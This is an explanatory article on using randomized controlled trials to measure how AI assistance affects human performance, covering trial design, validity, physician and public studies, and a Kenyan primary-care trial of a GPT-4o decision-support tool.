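# Randomized controlled trials as a way to evaluate AI assistance

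## What does a randomized trial of AI assistance measure?

In a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance, researchers randomly decide which participants use an AI system, or which tasks they use it for, and compare the results with those of work done without it. The method comes from medicine, and economists and other social scientists later adopted it. In recent years, researchers have used it to study doctors, programmers, lawyers and others who work with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models are more commonly evaluated with a static benchmark, a fixed set of test items that the model answers alone, with no person using its output.

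The two methods can give very different impressions of the same model. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six vignettes, or written patient cases. A randomly chosen half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works and search engines. The other half had only the usual resources and were told not to use language models. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physician's reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases, using a prompt they had refined over several rounds.

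The median score was 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for the doctors with GPT-4, and 74% for the doctors without it. After adjustment, the difference between the two groups of doctors was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a modest harm to a modest benefit.

GPT-4 is an old model now, and these figures are a poor guide to what current models do for doctors. But the 92% still describes how a model performed with a particular prompt, while the 2 points are a difference between groups of people. That difference depends on what the doctors typed, how much of the replies they believed, and how well they would have done without GPT-4.

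In *Long-Form Tasks*, a report for the British government's AI Safety Institute, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink make the same point about scientific work: a model that scores well on knowledge questions will not necessarily be good at helping a person. They tried to build a cheaper substitute for a human trial by having a model write full instructions for a laboratory task and other models grade them against an expert's rubric. But they could not tell whether good grades would mean good assistance in the laboratory, where much of the work is finding out why an experiment failed.

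### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Take one doctor and one case. Call her score on that case Y(1) if she works with the AI and Y(0) if she works without it. These are her two potential outcomes, and the effect of the AI on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because once she has worked the case one way she can no longer come to it fresh the other way. What researchers can estimate is the average treatment effect, the mean of that difference over a whole population:

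E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The effect of AI assistance can be positive, zero or negative. To estimate it, researchers need one group that uses AI and another that shows what would have happened to the first group without it. The difficulty is finding a second group similar enough to the first for a fair comparison.

There is no such group when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. Suppose a firm employs 100 analysts, and the 40 who are keen on new tools are also better at the job. The table shows how many reports each analyst would finish in a month.

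| Analysts | Without AI, Y(0) | With AI, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 keen adopters | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 60 others | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| All 100, on average | 9.6 | 11.2 | 1.6 |

If the firm lets everyone choose, the keen analysts adopt the AI and finish 13 reports while the others carry on at 8. A manager who compares users with non-users sees a gap of 5 and may well credit the AI with all of it. In general the gap splits into two parts:

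gap = average effect on the users + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0))

Here that is 1 + (12 − 8). Four of the five reports were there before anyone installed anything.

Comparing the keen analysts with their own past removes that error but introduces another. Suppose the firm bought a better database in the same month, and it let every analyst produce two extra reports. The keen analysts would go from 12 reports to 15, and the before-and-after comparison would show an effect of 3 reports, although the AI contributed only 1.

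Now suppose the firm picks 50 analysts at random, gives them the AI and keeps it from the rest. On average, each half contains 20 keen analysts and 30 others. With that split, the AI half averages 11.2 reports and the other half 9.6, and the difference of 1.6 is the true average effect. The new database adds two reports to both halves, so it cancels out. The manager does not have to measure keenness, or even think of it, because the draw does not depend on it or on anything else about the analysts. On average, random assignment makes the second term of the formula zero and makes the people with AI representative of everyone. But an unlucky draw that put 24 keen analysts in the AI half and 16 in the other would give a difference of 2.2, which is one reason why the size of a trial matters.

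A trial of rare-disease diagnosis shows how much this can matter with real doctors. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomized 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals to web search alone or web search plus RaDaR, a model trained for this task, and 76 finished. Both groups first worked without help, and accuracy was 11.5% in the search-only group and 13.3% in the RaDaR group. With their assigned tools, the groups reached 28.0% and 49.4%, respectively.

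A before-and-after study of the RaDaR group would have shown a gain of 36 points. But the doctors who never saw RaDaR also gained 16.5 points, from web search and whatever else changed between the two rounds. The randomized comparison estimates RaDaR's effect at 21.4 points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), which is still large. RaDaR's benchmark results would not have provided that estimate either. On the main test set, its five guesses included the right disease in 42.5% of cases when the record stopped before any diagnostic tests, and in 70.3% when the record continued almost to the diagnosis.

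Not every study has such a second group. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw an answer with cited sources from an assistant built on the model Llama-4 Scout, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. A second look alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but no physicians got a second look without the assistant, so we can't tell how much of the gain it explains.

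The argument above assumes that one person's AI access doesn't affect other people's results, and that "with AI" means the same thing for each participant. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials, and both assumptions had given them trouble. Coworkers share what they learn, and providers change a model partway through a study without announcing it. Randomization also determines only what people are told to use, so the effect of the assignment (the intention-to-treat effect) matches the effect of actual use only when people comply. The doctors assigned GPT-4 in the trial by Goh and colleagues seem to have complied. The researchers could recover 22 chat transcripts from the 25 doctors in the AI group, and all 22 showed them using it.

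### People, tasks, visits or clinics

Researchers have to decide what to randomize. Goh and Chen both randomized physicians and kept each one in the same condition throughout, which makes theirs parallel designs. The main strength of this design is that nobody in the control group has practised with the AI during the trial. The weakness is that some doctors are much better than others, and this variation can hide a modest effect unless the trial is large. Extra cases per doctor only partly solve this, because cases from the same doctor resemble one another. Goh and colleagues collected 244 completed cases but made only 50 random assignments, and their analysis had to account for this resemblance.

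A trial can also randomize tasks instead of people. A programmer might be randomly assigned to use AI on some bugs and not others. Because the same person does both, differences in skill between people have little effect on the comparison. A clinic can likewise randomize hundreds of patient visits in a few weeks with only a handful of doctors. But the effects of AI can carry over into tasks done without it. A doctor who picks up a useful question from the AI in one visit will probably ask it in the next, even if she is supposed to work without AI in that visit. The estimate also covers only the effect of having AI for a single task, while an employer may want to know the effect of having it all year.

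In a crossover design, each participant works for one period with AI and one without, in random order. Participants are compared with themselves, so the trial needs fewer people to reach a given precision. The drawback is carryover, in which the first period affects results in the second. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body before starting the second, but waiting does not remove what a person has learned. Random order does spread the effects of practice and fatigue evenly across the two conditions. The dermatology study had each doctor answer with and without help, but always in the same order, so it did not balance these effects.

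Where people work closely together, it may be better to randomize whole groups, such as clinics, classes or teams. This method, called cluster randomization, keeps spillover inside the group and includes it in the measured effect, which is often what a hospital wants to know when deciding whether to buy a system for everyone. But it leaves few independent units. Twenty clinics with fifty doctors each provide much less information than a thousand doctors assigned individually, because each clinic has its own patients, managers and habits. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an exercise in which RAND, an American policy research organization, assigned only 15 teams playing would-be attackers to plan a biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from 2023. RAND found no significant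 difference in how viable the plans were, but with 15 teams it could have reliably detected only a very large difference.

If a trial assigns teammates individually and then treats them as independent, the AI can influence the control group, and the result will look more precise than it is.

### Compared with what?

A randomized trial measures the effect of AI assistance relative to whatever the control group uses. Goh and colleagues let their control group use any conventional source, so the 2-point gain they found is what GPT-4 added to the resources doctors already had. If the control group had worked from memory, the gain might have been larger, but the comparison would have been less useful. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the comparisons that medical studies usually make: doctors against the model, doctors with the model against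 doctors without it, and the model alone against the model with a doctor. A hospital considering buying a tool needs the second comparison. The third helps show whether the doctor adds anything to the model. A good result on one comparison does not imply a good result on another.

The choice of comparison is more contentious in safety work. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* defines "material uplift" as whatever an AI model adds to an adversary's capability beyond what other public tools allow, such as internet search, open literature and community forums. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares Beam with Kimi K3, an AI model that was already available. Ten novices used Beam and ten others used Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam adds to the existing risk, but it cannot show how much either model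 helps compared with no AI.

Always comparing a new model with the previous one can hide how much the gains add up. If five successive releases each add 3 points, each trial will measure a small effect even though the total gain is 15 points. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Keeping a control group that uses plain web search fixes the baseline, but fewer and fewer people work that way. Either choice is acceptable if the trial report states which one was used.

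The treatment and control conditions should also differ only in whether participants have the AI. If the AI group gets an hour of training and a new interface as well, the trial measures the combined effect of the AI, the training and the interface.

### Four kinds of validity

Methodologists sort the ways a trial can mislead into four categories. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes these categories from a standard textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell and applies them to AI.

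A trial has construct validity if it measures what it set out to measure. A rubric score on a written vignette may be a poor proxy for diagnostic skill. A hard outcome such as deaths is more meaningful, but so many other things affect it that the AI's effect is difficult to detect.

A trial has internal validity if AI access, and nothing else, caused the difference between the groups. Randomization establishes internal validity at the start, but dropouts, leakage between groups or a change of model during the trial can undermine it.

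External validity is whether a trial's result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* compares the GPT-4 diagnosis trial with another in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. In that second trial, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). Even with the same model, the result for one medical task did not show what the result for the other would be.

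Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data are strong enough to support the claim. In the Beam trial, one participant with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Without that participant, the group's average falls from roughly 6.6 to roughly 1.1. The developers rightly said that their estimates were uncertain.

Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another. A trial with flawless randomization that measures the wrong outcome gives a trustworthy result, but not one that answers the question of interest.

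### The term "human uplift study"

In AI policy, these trials are usually called "human uplift studies". The name comes largely from work on misuse, where the worry was that a chatbot might raise a novice's abilities enough for them to do serious harm. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) listed "human uplift evaluations" among its methods and said they assess how bad actors might use advanced AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's later code of practice for AI developers mentions human uplift studies alongside benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as ways to evaluate systemic risks.

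Organizations use the word "uplift" for different things. Paskov and colleagues, several of them at RAND, apply it to trials and similar studies of how AI affects human performance in any field, harmful or not. The British institute's definition was about bad actors, but in *Long-Form Tasks* its own staff used the term for helping scientists. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that Anthropic's usage centres on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without defining a method, and that OpenAI rarely used the word, and then meant the improvement of one model version over another. That last usage involves no human participants. Uplift figures from these sources therefore can't be meaningfully averaged.

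The bigger problem with the word "uplift" is that it implies AI assistance helps. Even in biosecurity, the results are mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and non-significant advantage over the internet, and a randomized study of 153 novices whose success at laboratory tasks did not significantly improve with models from mid-2025. It also reports a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The effect can also be negative. The AI Safety Institute warned in the same 2024 document that language models were often wrong and might leave a novice less capable than before. Because the effect may not be positive, Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer, though they keep the term because everyone else uses it.

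A negative uplift is awkward to report, and researchers who expect improvement may not plan to look for harm. They might choose a statistical test that only detects gains, or record how fast people worked but not their mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends dropping the label "uplift" and naming the system, the outcome, the people and the comparison. For example, Goh and colleagues ran a randomized trial of the effect of GPT-4 access on the diagnostic reasoning scores of American generalist and emergency physicians, compared with conventional resources. This description is long, but it would work equally well if GPT-4 access had lowered the scores.

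## Why can a model outscore its users without helping them?

Goh and colleagues had not expected GPT-4 alone to score so far above both groups of doctors, including the group that could use it. The cases described real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized them. Its estimated lead over the control group was 16 percentage points, but it ran through the six cases only three times, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points.

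Some of GPT-4's lead may come from the scoring. Of the 19 points for each case, 12 were for listing findings that supported or opposed three candidate diagnoses, and 2 were for the final diagnosis. A language model will readily fill in every box of such a grid, while a doctor with about ten minutes per case may write little in some of them. GPT-4 also had more human help than "GPT-4 alone" suggests, since physicians had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and written up the results. But none of this explains why GPT-4 gave so little help to the doctors who had it, because they could have used it to fill in the boxes too.

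Goh and colleagues suspected that the doctors' prompts were worse than their own. Doctors who used chatbots more than once a month did score 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without, while less experienced users scored half a point lower. But the confidence intervals (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7) overlap so much that the difference between the groups could easily be chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats poor prompting and the other proposed explanations as untested hypotheses, which seems right.

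A larger trial, this time of the general public, shows more clearly what goes wrong. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant imagined falling ill, for example as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They then chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

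When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time and the participants 43%, with no significant difference between participants who had a model and those who did not. These models are now old, but the trial shows that a model can do well on medical scenarios by itself and still leave its users worse off than a search engine would.

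### Joint accuracy

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user working alone is right with probability h, and the model is right with probability m, independently of the user. When the user is wrong and the model is right, the user takes the advice with probability a. When the user is right and the model is wrong, the user abandons the right answer with probability c. The probability that the user ends up right is then:

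hm + h(1 − m)(1 − c) + (1 − h)ma

The first term covers the questions that the user and the model both get right. The second covers those where the user correctly ignores the model's bad advice, and the third covers those where the model's good advice corrects the user's mistake.

Suppose a user working alone is right on 75% of questions (h = 0.75), the model is right on 90% (m = 0.9), and their errors are independent. When only the model is right, the user adopts its answer 30% of the time (a = 0.3). When only the user is right, the user switches to the model's wrong answer 20% of the time (c = 0.2). These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a trial. Both are right on 67.5% of questions, the user keeps a correct answer when the model is wrong on 6%, and the user adopts the model's correct answer after getting the question wrong on 6.75%. Joint accuracy is therefore about 80%, which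 is 5 points above the user alone and 10 points below the model.

A better model would not help this user much. Even if the model were always right, joint accuracy would only reach about 0.83, because the user would still reject 70% of the correct advice on questions they would otherwise get wrong. Doubling a to 0.6 would help more, raising joint accuracy to 0.87. A user who simply copied the model would score 0.90, and one who could always tell whether their own answer or the model's was right would score 0.975.

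The formula assumes that the model is as accurate in conversation with the user as it is alone. In Bean and colleagues' study, however, a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of participants' conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario. If m is 0.69 in the example above, joint accuracy is 0.755, and the user gains almost nothing.

People were falling short of their AI systems well before they had chatbots. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper expressed every difference in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. The combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval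 0.53 to 0.74), but it fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two was better alone (0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a study that used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, a and c depend on h, and the users who most need a model are the least able to use it well.

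People who do worse than the AI alone may still do better with its help than without it, and that gain is what matters where law or safety requires a person to decide. The results also depended on the task. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do slightly better when people created something (0.19), although that gain was not statistically significant.

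### Where right answers get lost

The trial by Bean and colleagues shows roughly where users lost the right answer. The rate of right answers fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the user's final list.

The first loss is largely due to incomplete questions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. This is hardly the users' fault, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and a doctor would ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that benchmarks don't test this stage at all, because someone has already put every test case into words.

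The wording of a user's message matters as well as its completeness. Two participants in Bean's study described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Users can fail to get correct answers from a model even when they have the whole question on the screen. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) asked 650 online workers to answer questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, with the help of GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The workers could have copied out each question and submitted the model's answer, but they did so in only 34% of conversations. The researchers also examined more than 300 conversations in which a worker got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the worker the right answer in only 36% of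 them. In the others, its answer was wrong or unclear, often because the worker had asked a related question that left out something essential, such as a number in a maths problem.

Doctors also vary in what they give the model. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, many physicians pasted the whole vignette into ChatGPT, while others summarized it or asked about a narrower point.

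The second loss occurs when users see the right answer and don't adopt it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly in kidney specialists and other doctors. The doctors saw suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance, so nobody had to write a prompt. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctor corrected the answer in 85 of them, which puts *a* at about 0.48. Only 1 of the 69 answers that started out right became wrong after a doctor saw a wrong suggestion.

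These figures also allow a rough check of the formula. The doctors' first answers were right 25.4% of the time, and GPT-5 alone was right 77.1%. With a = 0.48 and c = 0, the formula predicts a joint accuracy of 53%. The doctors reached 57.5%, which is close for such a crude model.

*I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with physicians about how they use chatbots. Bentegeac and colleagues read those interviews as showing that physicians filter a chatbot's output through the reasoning they already have. This protects them from bad advice, and trials with planted errors show why they need that protection. But it can also lead them to reject a correct suggestion when their own reasoning is wrong.

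Sometimes users reject good advice because they can't tell it from bad advice. The models in Bean's trial mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions in the users' final lists, 38.7% were relevant, which is barely better than choosing at random from what the models had mentioned.

A third cause is that a chatbot may not fit the way people work. The user has to type a question, read several paragraphs and turn them into a decision. Scores did rise in the GPT-4 trial of patient management, but *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that each case took about 119 seconds longer. Volunteers working through vignettes can spare two minutes more easily than doctors in working clinics. In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI gave its input and a person then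 made the decision. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

### Can benchmarks or simulated users predict the result?

Bean and colleagues tested whether a model's exam scores could predict the results of human trials, which are slow and expensive. They collected 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

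Benchmarks can also exaggerate the difference between models. In the study by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. Among people using the models, the difference was 9 points if they went straight to the AI and 5 if they first tried the question themselves. These smaller differences might reasonably change a company's choice between a large model and a cheap one.

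Researchers can also have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, who held 300 conversations with the same three models. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. They were also much too uniform, with either all ten or none choosing the right course of action in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. How often they named relevant conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did, and their choices of what to do were only weakly related to real people's.

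Simulators improve when researchers train them on real conversations. Chang and colleagues trained one this way and tested it on questions left out of its training. The correlation between accuracy with simulated users and accuracy with real users rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8b. But giving the models the questions without any user produced correlations of 0.49 and 0.61. The untrained simulator therefore predicted accuracy with real users less well than testing the models alone did, and for Llama the trained simulator did only slightly better.

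*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its simulators imitated the background and writing style of particular users in maths tutoring and document writing, and their ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments. That may be good enough for choosing which assistants to test on people. But a simulator that matches people's ratings of an assistant may not predict whether they get the right answer with its help, and one that works for one population can fail for another. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulations underestimated AI agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular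 English.

For now, a simulated user is only as trustworthy as the human data it has been checked against, on the same task and with similar people. Simulation does not replace a trial, but it can make one more efficient by ruling out poor designs beforehand.

### Redesigning the collaboration

If users ask incomplete questions and discount good answers, a different way of working might help more than a different model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 70 American clinicians in December 2024 and January 2025. The trial used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and also a version of GPT-4, but with instructions that set out a fixed procedure. The clinician and GPT-4 each analysed the case, then GPT-4 summarised where they agreed and disagreed and briefly critiqued each diagnosis. At the start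 of each session, a team member also showed the clinicians how to paste in the whole vignette, which dealt with incomplete questions.

The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. Clinicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first and then saw GPT-4's scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of clinicians who used it.

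This is much better than the 2-point gain in the earlier trial, but the 75% baseline may be too low. It is the average of the first answers from clinicians in the second-opinion group, rather than from a separate control group, and these clinicians knew that help was coming and may not have tried as hard as they would have without it. The nephrology trial, which had both kinds of baseline, gives a reason to worry about this. Doctors who were about to see GPT-5's suggestions got 25.4% right at first, while doctors in the control group got 37.2%. The AI's benefit was therefore 32 points when measured against the doctors' own first answers, but only 20 against the control group. Everett's baseline is probably less distorted, since it almost matches the 74% that Goh's control group scored on the same cases.

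Everett and colleagues credit the new procedure for the improvement, and they may well be right. But no group in their trial used the ordinary chatbot, so their claim depends on comparing two trials a year apart. The later participants were also more used to AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial.

The new procedure also had problems. When clinicians answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases after they consulted GPT-4, but went down in 12. GPT-4 also tended to repeat the clinicians' answers despite instructions to disregard them, which makes it less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of these cases, GPT-4's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when GPT-4 went first.

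### Stronger models and better training

Perhaps GPT-4's poor result in 2023 came from testing an early model with people who had not learned to use it. Later trials support part of this explanation. The table compares four trials of doctors. The first three measure diagnostic reasoning, and the last measures how often the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | Model alone |
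|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with a fixed procedure | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the first trial, doctors with AI closed about a tenth of the gap between unaided doctors' scores and the model's. In the others, they closed between half and four-fifths of it. So AI assistance can help doctors with this kind of task, and the null result of 2023 is no longer typical. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial of 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also found that access to GPT-4o significantly improved performance on vignettes. But the model alone still had the highest average score in all four trials in the table.

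The Pakistani trial is the usual evidence for training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 physicians completed vignettes between December 2024 and May 2025, using conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4o. After adjustment, GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, every participant had first taken 20 hours of training, including how to recognize the AI's mistakes.

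Because both groups were trained, the trial measures GPT-4o's effect on trained physicians, and it doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the training. The low starting point could account for much of the gain. In the illustrative example above, lowering h from 0.75 to 0.45 with everything else unchanged increases the user's gain from 5 points to 14, because there are more wrong answers to correct. To measure what training adds, researchers would have to randomize the training as well as access to the AI.

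The nephrology trial is the better test of a stronger model. GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4, and the doctors did not have to prompt it, yet they scored about 20 points lower than it did. Their 20-point gain over the control group is a generous estimate, because the control group had no other resources to consult. A more capable model might still narrow the gap by asking users for missing details or explaining itself more convincingly. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but said it was unclear whether the people using them would do better too.

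Results on vignettes can't justify removing the doctor, even though that would close the gap completely. Vignettes leave out the work of questioning and examining a patient, and even on vignettes the models were not always better. In the Pakistani trial, physicians outscored GPT-4o in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the research, said these cases involved warning signs and details of context that the AI seemed to have missed.

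## Do clinicians and their patients do better with AI?

A vignette ends when the doctor writes down an answer. Real patients may recover despite the wrong treatment or get worse despite the right one, so a trial that aims to show a health benefit has to follow them after they leave the clinic. Few trials of language models have done this. One of the first large ones took place in Kenya in 2025.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

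*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tool AI Consult in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. The trial involved clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to ask.

The clinical officer types notes into the electronic record as usual, and OpenAI's GPT-4o checks them in the background. A green signal means no problem, yellow a minor one and red a critical one. The officer can read the advice, copy parts of it into the notes or ignore it. The officer doesn't have to write a prompt, but GPT-4o works only from the notes.

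In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes seeing a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Stories like this explain why clinicians value the tool, but they don't show how often its advice helps, makes no difference or does harm.

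The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer could apply what they learned from one alert to the next patient. They didn't randomize clinics, so officers from both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases, which may have exposed the control group to the tool's advice. A configuration error also briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

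Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. In the AI group, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34).

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or more specialized care, died, or suffered an error such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and the physicians on the panel judged the events patients reported. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

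NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. The figure comes from an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08). Before adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI. The adjustment accounts for the clinic and clinical officer each patient visited, which matters because the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585.

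This can reverse a result. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and AI cuts both rates by a quarter, to 3% and 0.75%. If three-quarters of the AI patients but only a quarter of the control patients attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is 2.4% with AI and 1.75% without. AI helps at both clinics but looks harmful when their results are combined. Something similar presumably happened in the Kenyan data.

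So the adjusted estimate is the better one, but it depends on a statistical model, unlike the raw counts, and it is not statistically significant. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers put the effect of AI at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

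### Better notes and better health

Researchers distinguish process measures, which describe what clinicians do, from patient outcomes, which describe what happens to patients' health. In Kenya, AI Consult clearly improved the panel's ratings, a process measure, but did not clearly improve the patient outcome.

AI Consult may have improved the notes more than the care. GPT-4o reviewed what officers wrote, and officers could copy its suggestions into the same record that the panel later rated, so a diagnosis may have become more precise on file without changing the patient's treatment. The trial's other measures give this some support. Among the 315 patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group. The researchers also found no significant difference in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children. But care did change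 a little, since spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents per patient lower with AI, while GPT-4o cost 4 cents. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so it needs confirming.

Clinicians also did not follow much of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases.

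Even a correct entry in the record may not lead to further care. Clinicians in both groups judged about half of the patients they assessed to be at risk of diabetes, but fewer than 6% of those patients had a test. It can also be hard to tell whether a change in a process measure is good or bad. The proportion judged to be at risk was slightly lower with AI (50% against 54%), which could mean that clinicians missed people who needed attention. It could also mean, as Agweyu and colleagues suggest, that GPT-4o had identified patients who already had diabetes, so that they no longer counted as merely at risk.

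The outcome left little room for improvement, because about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. If an officer catches high blood pressure or a heart defect, the benefit may not appear for years.

Process measures are still useful because every visit produces a diagnosis and a treatment decision, so a trial can detect changes in these with far fewer patients than it would need to detect changes in health. They are strong evidence of a health benefit when other research has shown that the decision improves health, as it has for treating high blood pressure. A panel's approval of a note is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how much a better-rated note improves a patient's health.

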